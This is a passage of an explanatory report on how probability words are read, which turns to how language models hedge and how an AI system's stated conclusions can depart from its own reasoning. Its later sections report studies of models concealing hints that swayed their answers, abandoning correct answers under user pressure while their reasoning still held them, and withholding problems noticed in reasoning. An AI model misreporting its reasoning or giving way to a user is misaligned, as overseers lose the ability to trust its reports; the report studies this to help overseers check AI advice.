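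Putting the range in brackets worked far better, but Mandel and Irwin hesitate to recommend it. The bracketed range defines the word in general, but readers may take it as the analyst's estimate for the particular event. If the scanner memo's conclusion read "delivery by March is unlikely (20–45%)", an administrator could easily think the AI system had been unable to narrow the odds further, when it had given figures that multiply to 34%. The format also fails when an analyst's own range is 75–85%, because no single term on the US scale covers it. Mandel and Irwin therefore suggest leaving out the words and giving only the analyst's own range.

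Mandel and Irwin also report an experiment that tried this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, using NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants saw a table of the terms and then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the version, it said that half of them were likely or unlikely to survive, or likely or unlikely to die. The forecast gave the word, its range, or both. Among people who had seen the full table, overlap with the NATO ranges was about 40% for the word alone, 72% for the word with its range and 75% for the range alone, so adding the word to the range had no measurable benefit.

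In the words-only group, the typical best estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost identical, at about 50%, even though these people had seen the NATO terms moments earlier. This is partly because many of them seem to have answered "fifty-fifty" to mean that they didn't know. In this group, 37% gave an answer within a point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. With the people who answered near 50% removed, the typical estimates moved back into the official ranges, but readers of words still agreed less with the scale than readers of numbers did.

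That result is more extreme than the one from the mostly Australian volunteers, whose average best estimate for "unlikely" was 29%. The volunteers had signed up to hear about a research project and may have been more attentive than members of a paid online panel. In both studies, readers with better number skills also gave estimates closer to the scale. It would be unwise to assume that a hospital administrator or a minister reads "likely" and "unlikely" as meaning the same thing. The gap between the two samples is also a reason to distrust any single figure for what a word means to people in general.

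People who use probability words in their work interpret them more consistently than others do, but some still contradict themselves within a short survey. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Participants gave best estimates and upper and lower limits for the words at separate points, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave inconsistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". A quarter of the analysts is only about ten people, so the exact share is uncertain.

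The analysts were about evenly split between preferring words and preferring numbers, while most of the other participants preferred numbers. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

### The advice inside a probability word

A probability word conveys how likely an event is, and it also draws attention either to the event happening or to the possibility that it won't. Psychologists call this effect on attention directionality. For example, most people take both "some chance" and "doubtful" to mean a low probability. But you might lay an extra place for a friend who says there is "some chance" they will come to dinner, and you probably wouldn't if they said it was "doubtful".

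A difference in wording can change decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of being effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so the people judging the treatment were apparently responding to something other than the odds.

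Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied how an adviser's use of probability words or numbers affects trust in the adviser. In their first experiment, 258 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that a substantial rise was "unlikely", "likely", "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants were then told that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock if the probability was high and not buying it if the probability was low. They also learned whether the stock had gone up or down, and then rated the adviser.

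When the adviser said the stock had a high chance of rising, people's opinion of the adviser didn't depend on whether the forecast was a word or a number. When the forecast was low, people thought less of an adviser who had said "unlikely" than of one who had said "20%" if the stock then rose, and more if it fell. A second experiment with 601 people, using 25% and 75%, gave the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so people credit or blame the adviser for that advice. "About a 20% chance" points less clearly in either direction. It still mentions the chance of a gain, which may even sound attractive to someone who expects most stocks to do worse.

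In the second experiment, people also rated how clearly the adviser had conveyed a probability and a recommendation. Low forecasts given in words conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while those given in numbers did the reverse. This fits an old finding that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words. The result also helps explain why a forecaster's reputation can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for whether the implied advice had turned out well, the forecast's numerical accuracy was almost unrelated to how credible the adviser seemed.

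Participants in this experiment read "unlikely" as 48% on average, much higher than the 25% that the researchers had chosen as its equivalent. That makes the effect harder to dismiss as a difference in perceived odds. If people had judged "unlikely" more harshly because they took it to be a bolder forecast than 25%, they should have read it as less than 25%. However, the investment was imaginary, and each participant saw one forecast from one adviser. An overseer who works with the same source for months might learn how to interpret its words.

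For the scanner, "there is some chance of delivery by March" and "delivery by March is doubtful" are both defensible summaries of a 34% chance. The first implies that the hospital should book patients, and the second that it should hold off. Someone who checked the sentences against the analysis would accept both as descriptions of the odds. Either recommendation may lack support, but neither sentence states one openly. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give the forecast as a number and argue for their advice separately.

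### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence reports express two kinds of uncertainty, likelihood and analytic confidence, which readers mix up. Likelihood is how probable an event is, such as the scanner arriving by March. Analytic confidence is how strong the basis for that estimate is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a country might also give a particular party there a 50% chance of winning an election. An hour's reading could change the election estimate a lot, but it wouldn't change the coin estimate.

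In the scanner memo, for example, the inputs were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If they come from good records and each might be off by 0.02, the chance of delivery is between about 31% and 37%. If they are rough guesses that might each be off by 0.1, the range is about 21% to 50%. The best estimate is about 34% in both cases. Low confidence widens the range around that estimate and gives the hospital a reason to telephone the factory before deciding.

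British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. Under the UK government guidance, the rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Analysts should also state briefly where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. In the United States, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

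Readers confuse confidence with probability. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, both analysts and other participants treated confidence as partly a matter of probability. A change in stated confidence should mainly widen or narrow the range a reader considers plausible, but it did more to shift the estimate itself. Someone who reads that an attack is likely, and that the analysts have low confidence in this judgement, may conclude that an attack is less likely than the report said.

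The agencies' own history makes the confusion understandable. A US National Intelligence University (NIU) paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, traces how they came to report confidence. Kent's essay did not discuss it. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but soon stopped. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. Official standards then required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so each agency set its own criteria. Complaints from senior readers led to the rule about separate sentences, first as guidance in 2013 and then in the 2015 directive. According to NIU, the disputes continued, and "moderate" seems to have become the default rating for most reports.

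Part of the trouble is that probability and confidence overlap. NIU gives the example of analysts who judge, with low confidence, that an imaginary country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow. It calls this nonsensical, since weak evidence cannot justify near certainty about such an event. Moderate confidence that an invasion is probable makes sense. The same evidence therefore limits both ratings. A reader who lowers the odds on seeing "low confidence" is sometimes correcting an analyst who should have lowered them already, but if the analyst has done so, the reader lowers the odds a second time for the same weakness.

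### Do numbers make people rash?

Agencies avoid numbers even though numbers convey likelihood better than words. The UK government says it uses words so that readers don't think its judgements are more precise than they are, since most don't rest on quantitative data. A similar reason appears in a 2007 US estimate: numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The fear is that a minister who sees "65%" will assume it was calculated and act more boldly than the evidence justifies.

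Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They recruited 407 national security officials on advanced military courses, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public online. In the first of two experiments, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or mission to aid local forces. Some read the risks in words and others in percentages. All then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

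Numbers made people more cautious. Among the online participants, average support for action fell by 0.45 points when the risks were given as percentages. In one group of 199 officials, it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials in the other group, overall support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

The results from the two groups of officials conflict less than these averages suggest. The group of 199 saw only one case, a hostage rescue with middling odds. The group of 208 saw several cases, and numbers reduced their support for that same rescue by 0.92 points, slightly more than in the other group. Numbers had no clear effect on their support for the drone strike or the aid mission. The evidence that numbers restrain officials therefore comes mostly from the hostage rescue, but in no scenario did numbers consistently make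 people keener to act, which was the original fear.

The rescue scenario suggests a reason, though the experiment did not test it. In the version with words, the hostages are "likely" to be at the suspected compound, and if they are there, special forces are "very likely" to bring them out alive, which sounds promising. In the version with numbers, the chances are 65% and 80%. Since 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, the mission is only slightly more likely to succeed than fail, and if it fails, the captors will almost certainly kill the hostages. Readers can multiply the percentages, or at least sense roughly what the result will be, but they can't multiply "likely" by "very likely". Friedman and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They also point out that caution is not always right, because governments should sometimes act on incomplete information.

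Their second experiment gives more support to the sceptics. Participants estimated probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. The researchers scored the answers by squaring the gap between the estimate and the truth, so a person who gave 95% to a false statement did much worse than one who gave 70%. People using numbers scored worse, by 14% among officials and 11% among the public. They chose extreme values more often, and this overconfidence accounted for the difference.

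Most of the gap came from the weakest estimators. Without the bottom quarter of scorers, it shrank to 5% among officials and 3% among the public, and in the better half it disappeared. The gap also depends on what number the researchers assigned to each phrase, and one alternative choice cut it to 6% and 4%. People may avoid the phrase "almost certain" in cases where they would readily write 95%. If so, using phrases limited their overconfidence. Training might also help, since other research has found that an hour's instruction noticeably reduces overconfidence in such forecasts.

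The two results concern different people, those who read probabilities and those who produce them. An overseer mainly reads them, and the experiments found no sign that numbers encourage readers to be reckless. The risk of overconfidence lies with whoever produces the estimate. With AI advice, that is a language model using words it learned from human writing. An overseer who wants to avoid false precision can ask for a range or a round figure. "About one chance in three" implies less precision than "33.6%" and is much clearer than "unlikely".

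Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to the probability words in its reports between 2004 and 2011, writing for example that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because they thought the figures would look like scientific measurements. According to the official who ran the trial, they got used to the practice, and it drew more attention to their judgements.

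Some writers also prefer words because they can then mislead readers without lying. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found in two experiments that people use language strategically when they want to persuade. An expert who knows that the chance of something is 57%, but wants the audience to think it is higher, would be lying if they wrote "66%". They could truthfully write "it is probable", which has much the same effect on the audience.

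### How a vague word hides a mismatch

An overseer could check the original scanner memo by multiplying its three figures. Suppose that the analysis, like the conclusion, used words instead. On NATO's scale, chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are all "likely", so the memo would say that the factory is likely to finish on time, that the scanner is then likely to clear customs, and that a haulier is then likely to have a vehicle free. It would still conclude that delivery is likely.

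Even an overseer who knew the scale could not show that this conclusion was wrong. If "likely" means 60% for each of the three steps, the chance of delivery is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If it means 90%, the chance is about 73%, which is itself "likely". The US scale is a little narrower. If the factory is "very likely" to finish and the other two steps are "likely", the chance of delivery is between 24% and 61%, so the conclusion holds only if all three chances are near the top of their ranges. An overseer could reasonably find this suspicious but could not call it a mismatch, because the words can be read so that the analysis and the conclusion agree.

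Vagueness in the conclusion alone can have the same effect. Suppose the analysis keeps its figures but the bottom line reads "there is a fair chance of delivery by March". An overseer who uses "fair chance" as General Gray did will compare it with the 34% in the analysis, find that they match and approve the memo. The administrator may then read "fair chance" as good odds and book the patients. Both read the sentence carefully, and the overseer also checked the arithmetic, but they understood the phrase differently. Rereading the analysis would not reveal that difference.

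Kent's board had the same difficulty with "a serious possibility". Its members took the phrase to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so almost any analysis of the threat to Yugoslavia would have supported it under someone's reading. The planning official learned what Kent had meant only because he happened to be talking with Kent and thought to ask for the odds. An overseer can likewise ask an AI system for the odds before approving its memo, and then compare that figure with the analysis.

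## Probability words written by language models

Asking an AI system for the odds helps only if the words it uses match its numerical estimates. The system expresses its estimate as a word, which the reader interprets before making a decision. People interpret the same word differently, so the reader may misunderstand the estimate even if the system chose the word well.

Suppose the system estimates a 34% chance that the hospital scanner will be delivered by March, as the memo's figures imply. It chooses a phrase that it would itself interpret as 42%, and the administrator reads the phrase as 52%. Neither error is large, but together they make delivery by March seem slightly more likely than not, when the system's estimate implied a probable delay. If the administrator had instead read the phrase as 32%, ten points below the system's interpretation, the errors would have mostly cancelled.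 When errors of 8 and 10 points are unrelated, their typical combined size is √(8² + 10²), or about 13 points.

### What the words mean to a model

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 probability expressions stands for. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression. The researchers compared the answers with a review of 20 studies of how people interpret the same words.

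On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all of them agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher percentages than people do. The models disagreed most about "possible", which also had the largest gap, averaging about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People disagree about "possible" too, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about even odds. The upward shift may be a couple of percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is weak.

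If a model uses probability words the same way it interprets them, readers will tend to infer lower odds than the model assigned. A patient told that side effects are "unlikely" would then be too reassured. This tendency appears in averages, though, and the human figures come from older studies. Individual readers also vary too much for an overseer to correct for the shift by adding a few percentage points.

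Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's words and numbers agree. They gave the model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. The median across the 19 models was 7.6 points, about the size of the system's error in the scanner example. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points, and four models did worse than that. An overseer who asks a small, cheap model what number its "unlikely" stands for may therefore get one that bears little relation to the word.

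### What the words are worth when a model uses them

A model can define "very likely" sensibly and still attach it to answers that are often wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions and prompted several models to hedge their answers to test questions. For each expression, they then calculated the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. These are some of their results for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

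| Expression | Value to people | Value when GPT-4o writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On these science questions, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The exact values aren't very reliable, because they come from one dataset and a model released in 2024, and the value of zero for "likely" suggests that few answers contained the word. The problem also appeared on a set of school maths problems, where anyone who read GPT-4o's hedges as if a person had written them would have done worse than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

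### Estimating a model's confidence

A hedge may not reflect how likely a claim is to be true, either because the model's confidence is misplaced or because its wording doesn't match its confidence. To separate these causes, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the wording. A common method is to ask the model the same question many times. If nine out of ten new answers are compatible with the original one, the model's confidence in the original answer is 0.9. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, or its internal activations, but these require more access to the model than most users have.

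Repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a study that used a measure of this kind on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the measure gave the right one higher confidence 79% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. The paper illustrates the practical effect with an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers means losing more than half of the correct ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which presents a method for rewriting hedges after the model has answered, found repeated sampling the most robust of the signals it tested but noted that generating so many answers takes a lot of computation.

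An easy alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, but models tend to overrate answers that appear to be their own. In one test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, the average totals were between about 198% and 315%, depending on how they measured confidence, compared with about 135% to 243% when they presented it as the user's answer. An overseer who asks for the odds of on-time delivery should therefore also ask, separately, for the odds of a delay. If the two add up to much more than 100%, neither figure is usable as it stands.

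### Training a model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose hedges that match their sampled confidence. The method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creates training examples from a model's own answers:

1. Draw several answers to a question. The researchers drew ten.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in their experiments because nearly all the answers contained only one.
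3. For each claim, calculate the share of the other answers that do not contradict it.
4. Look up the matching hedge in a table. A share between 0.55 and 0.70 gives "likely", for example, and one between 0.80 and 0.90 gives "very likely".
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.

The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learned to add suitable hedges without repeated sampling. This training did not require knowing which answers were correct. They scored the match between wording and confidence on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. One model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 0.52 before training. Instructing it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58, while training raised it to 0.78. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy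 fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

The table assigns "impossible" to any claim with a confidence of 0.1 or less, and about a third of the trained model's answers on the main test included that word. If a reader asks who directed a film, the model may give its best guess by saying it is "impossible" that a certain person did. The word means only that the model's other guesses were different, but the reader will take it as a denial, so "this is a guess" would be clearer.

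The experiments covered only short factual questions, such as who directed a film, and Eikema and colleagues warn that a trained model can still be confidently wrong. Forecasts are also difficult because the method measures the model's confidence, not the likelihood of the event. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times, that the scanner has a 34% chance of arriving by March. Because the answers agree, under this method it would write that delivery by then is certainly unlikely. A reader who confuses confidence with likelihood could easily misunderstand that.

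### Whether newer models hedge consistently

An overseer who uses the same AI system for months might hope to learn what its hedges mean, even if the system uses them differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge a model used, they calculated its average sampled confidence in sentences containing that hedge. They checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

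For GPT-5, the average prediction error was 0.11 on new questions from the same task and 0.26 on questions from other tasks. What an overseer learned from its memos on deliveries might therefore not help much with its memos on contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of 0.08 and 0.12, probably partly because its hedges all went with similar levels of confidence. If "likely" and "perhaps" accompany nearly the same confidence, the confidence behind each word is easy to predict, but a reader learns little from which one the model chose. For most models, the ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving out the unhedged sentences cut the average correlation between rankings from 0.86 to 0.39.

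Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, hedge more but not more accurately. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning texts. After this training, the decisiveness score for the wording of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on graduate-level questions, while an estimate of its confidence based on its internal activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had picked up phrases of hesitation and self-correction without becoming less confident. In tests on other reasoning models, prompts asking them to match their wording to their confidence made almost no difference.

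These results depend on how researchers measure confidence. Across whole chains of thought, Gani and colleagues found that decisive wording correlated with confidence at 0.63 when they estimated confidence from text probabilities, but at only 0.10 when they used repeated sampling. A developer could therefore report that a model's hedges match its confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the method.

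### What readers infer from wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how people judge a model's answers from its explanations. They asked 301 people to estimate, for 40 questions each, the chance that a model's answer was correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves.

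People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they put more confidence in the right answer about 60% of the time. Confidence scores calculated from the models' text probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so those probabilities contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not include. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

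In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest were a single sentence giving the answer and the hedge, and the longest were typically around 100 words. People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A longer analysis may therefore make overseers more confident in its conclusion without making them any better at judging it. According to Duan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that the exact phrasing of hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." affects how far people rely on a model.

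Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the hedge matched the model's confidence. People judged the model's reliability better in these cases, but they did no better than before at answering the questions themselves. A hedge can warn people that an answer may be wrong, but they still need another way to find the right one. An administrator who reads "I am not sure" can telephone the factory, but the participants had no similar way to check.

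The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. All are now obsolete, so their accuracy and confidence are weak evidence about current systems. The effects of hedges and length on readers are more likely to have lasted, since they depend on people, though daily AI users may have become more wary of long answers.

### Matching the model's confidence or matching the analysis

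A probability word in an AI system's conclusion can match the system's confidence but contradict its written analysis. Suppose a system writes a memo concluding that a scanner is likely to arrive by March. When asked the question ten times, the system answers yes seven times, so "likely" fits its 70% confidence. But the probabilities in the memo's analysis multiply to 34%, which would make delivery by March unlikely. An overseer can check the conclusion against the analysis by reading the memo, but checking it against the system's confidence requires running the system many times.

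Most research on hedging, including the work of Eikema, Gani, Liu and their colleagues, compares a model's wording with its confidence. The closest measurements of whether the wording matches the model's analysis compare its chain of thought with its final answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Chinese research institute BAAI, used an AI judge to count cases in which the two expressed different degrees of certainty. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 6.9% on university course problems and 34.7% on word puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 14.5% and 57.9%. A preview of the newer Gemini 3 Pro had rates of 0% and 15.8%, but the researchers ran it only once on each question. All these rates are rough because the test included only 41 course problems and about 20 puzzles.

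Some of these cases may be harmless, because a model can express doubt early in its reasoning and then resolve it. Words of doubt in a chain of thought are also an unreliable sign of the model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that "maybe" and "perhaps" were among the words associated with higher confidence in the final answer.

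When a model's reasoning expresses doubt that its answer omits, it is harder to argue that the model resolved the doubt if the evidence cannot settle the question. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, showed 16 models videos of simple physical events, some of which hid the outcome or stopped before it. The models often gave a definite answer anyway. The researchers examined about a hundred such answers from each of six models. For the model with the highest rate, 24% of these answers left out doubt expressed in the reasoning.

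With a prompt instructing the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 Pro did so for 64% of the unanswerable questions, up from 18%. It wrongly declined to answer only 1.7% of the answerable ones. This prompt may have worked when those that Gani and colleagues tried did not because saying whether the evidence settles a question is probably easier than choosing between "likely" and "very likely".

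Both comparisons match a chain of thought with a short answer to a test question. In a memo, the overseer sees an analysis that the system wrote for readers, which may already leave out doubts that appeared in the chain of thought. The overseer would then find no mismatch between the analysis and the bottom line.

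## How a model's conclusion can depart from its own analysis

An AI system can reason soundly and still give its reader the wrong conclusion. Most of the evidence comes from short test questions, as it does for hedging. Some faults leave a mismatch between a memo's analysis and its conclusion, which an overseer could find by reading the memo. Other faults also affect the analysis, so that it agrees with the conclusion.

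### A slip at the last step

In the simplest case, a model works out the right answer and then states a different one. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found this with logic puzzles that use invented operators. One operator, BLIF, gives "true" only if its first input is true and its second is false. They gave each model the rule as a table and asked questions such as this one: if A is true, B is false and C is true, what is (A BLIF B) BLIF C? The bracket comes first, and true BLIF false is true. The next step is therefore true BLIF true, which is false, so the answer is "false".

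Longer puzzles chain up to ten such steps. With seven steps, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, got 31 of 450 puzzles wrong. In all 31, every step of its written working was correct and the last one gave "true", but the model then answered "false". The researchers showed each piece of working to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times. When the researchers ran the original puzzles again at the same setting, the error recurred 46% of the time, so asking each question twice would have exposed about half of the errors.

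On a separate set of 300 seven-step puzzles, Claude made 34 errors of the same kind. It made none when the prompt required it to fill in the result of every step. Its working in those 34 cases was already correct, so better working can't explain the improvement. Rao and colleagues nonetheless take it as evidence that the model can compute correctly with guidance. Their printed example of the prompt also ends with a labelled line for the final answer, which may have helped the model copy its last result correctly.

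These puzzles are a poor guide to how often such slips occur in advice. GPT-4o made no errors on the seven-step puzzles, and Claude made only five on the eight-step ones, so the high rate was limited to one model at one puzzle length. A puzzle's answer also only has to repeat the last line of the working, while a memo's bottom line has to condense pages of evidence, which leaves more room for error and makes an error harder to prove. A memo may also open with its bottom line, whereas a puzzle's answer follows the working. Because models write text from beginning to end, a model that opens this way commits to a conclusion before writing the analysis, unless it has already worked out the answer in a chain of thought.

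### Conclusions that come from something the reasoning omits

A model's answer can also depend on something that its reasoning never mentions. Researchers test for this by planting a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option. The hint might be that a professor favours that option, or that it appears in a leaked answer key.
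3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, its faithfulness score is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% in Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. The Anthropic researchers also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. When this training led models to rely on hints more, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

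*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps, some with invented arithmetic, and arrived at 4. Tests of its internal workings suggested the steps had little effect on the answer. A reader who checked this derivation could have found the bad arithmetic, but most advice contains steps that are harder to check. Suppose the administrator mentions, when asking for the scanner memo, that she has already promised patients appointments in March. The system might settle on "likely" for that reason and then raise its three estimates to fit. The conclusion would follow from the analysis, and nothing in the memo would show where the estimates came from.

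Newer models vary a lot in how often they acknowledge hints. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to the view of an authority (53.9%). Similar cues arise in ordinary advice, since people often ask follow-up questions and say what they or their boss already think. The scores also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall results that differed by up to about 13 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

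Similar problems occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and supported each answer with different reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it. An overseer could use the same method by asking an AI system whether supplier A is better than supplier B and then, in a new conversation, whether B is better than A. If the answer is yes both times, at least one analysis leads to the wrong conclusion, however convincing it looks.

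### Giving way to the user

When users question an answer they don't like, models sometimes change it even though the user has offered no new evidence. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested whether the reasoning changes along with the answer. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 700 general-knowledge questions, then challenged it eight times on each question. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer.

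In one example, a user asked a model where tonsil tissue is commonly found, and the model correctly chose option C, a place between two folds of tissue. The user then asked, "Are you sure?" The model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, but it told the user that the answer was D, all three of the listed sites.

With its chain of thought on, the model abandoned a correct answer on 67 questions. In 34 of these, about half, its reasoning still reached the correct answer when it first did so, contradicting what it told the user. With the chain of thought off, the model abandoned a correct answer on 179 questions, and what it wrote still supported the correct answer in only 23. Reasoning therefore made the model much less likely to abandon a correct answer. On a harder set of questions, the model abandoned a correct answer 40 times, and its reasoning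 again contradicted what it told the user in half of them. On school maths problems the proportion was only 32%, probably because the answer to such a problem is the last line of the calculation.

Li and colleagues suspect that this happens mainly when a model reasons in a separate channel from its answer. GPT-OSS-20B, which has such a channel, contradicted its own reasoning in 21 of the 31 cases in which it gave way. Gemma 4, which they set up to reason in the same text as its answer, did so in 6 of 30. If they are right, a memo that contains both the analysis and the conclusion may be less prone to this fault than an answer that follows hidden reasoning. The samples are small, though, and the two models differ in other ways.

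The researchers also tried to fix mismatches between the reasoning and the answer by having the model write a new answer to match the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, this replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 56% of the cases where it was used, and corrected a wrong answer in only 13%. After several challenges, the reasoning discussed both the user's wrong option and the correct one, and the new answer often chose the wrong one. A mismatch is therefore a good reason for an overseer to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning or the answer is right.

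### Problems that the answer leaves out

A model can also notice a problem while reasoning and not mention it to the user. On an anatomy question, the open-weight model Step-3.5-Flash reasoned from the structure of the airways that option A was correct. A supposed answer key in the prompt listed C as correct. The model noted in its reasoning that the key contradicted the anatomy, decided to follow it anyway, and gave the user only the letter C.

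This example comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study of 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models chose the wrong option a hint had pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

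The 55.4% figure is probably too high an estimate of how often models would hide such an influence in a written report. Many of the answers were a single letter, so they left out all explanation, including any mention of the hint. A word search can also miss a paraphrased mention of the hint or count an unrelated use of a word such as "source". And a model might have chosen some of the wrong options without any hint.

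The longer answers are more worrying for anyone who relies on advice. One question concerned patients with diabetes, and the hint favoured the claim that mineral crusts are less likely to form on their catheters. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 recognised evidence for a different option. But its answer supported the hinted claim, saying that diabetes makes urine more dilute, which leaves fewer minerals to form crusts. This explanation appeared nowhere in the reasoning, but a reader who saw only the answer would have found an analysis that supported its conclusion. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would not tell the user that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young regards this as evidence of deliberate suppression. It may also be ordinary editing, since writers often leave out what they think will confuse the reader, but the user loses the same information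 either way.

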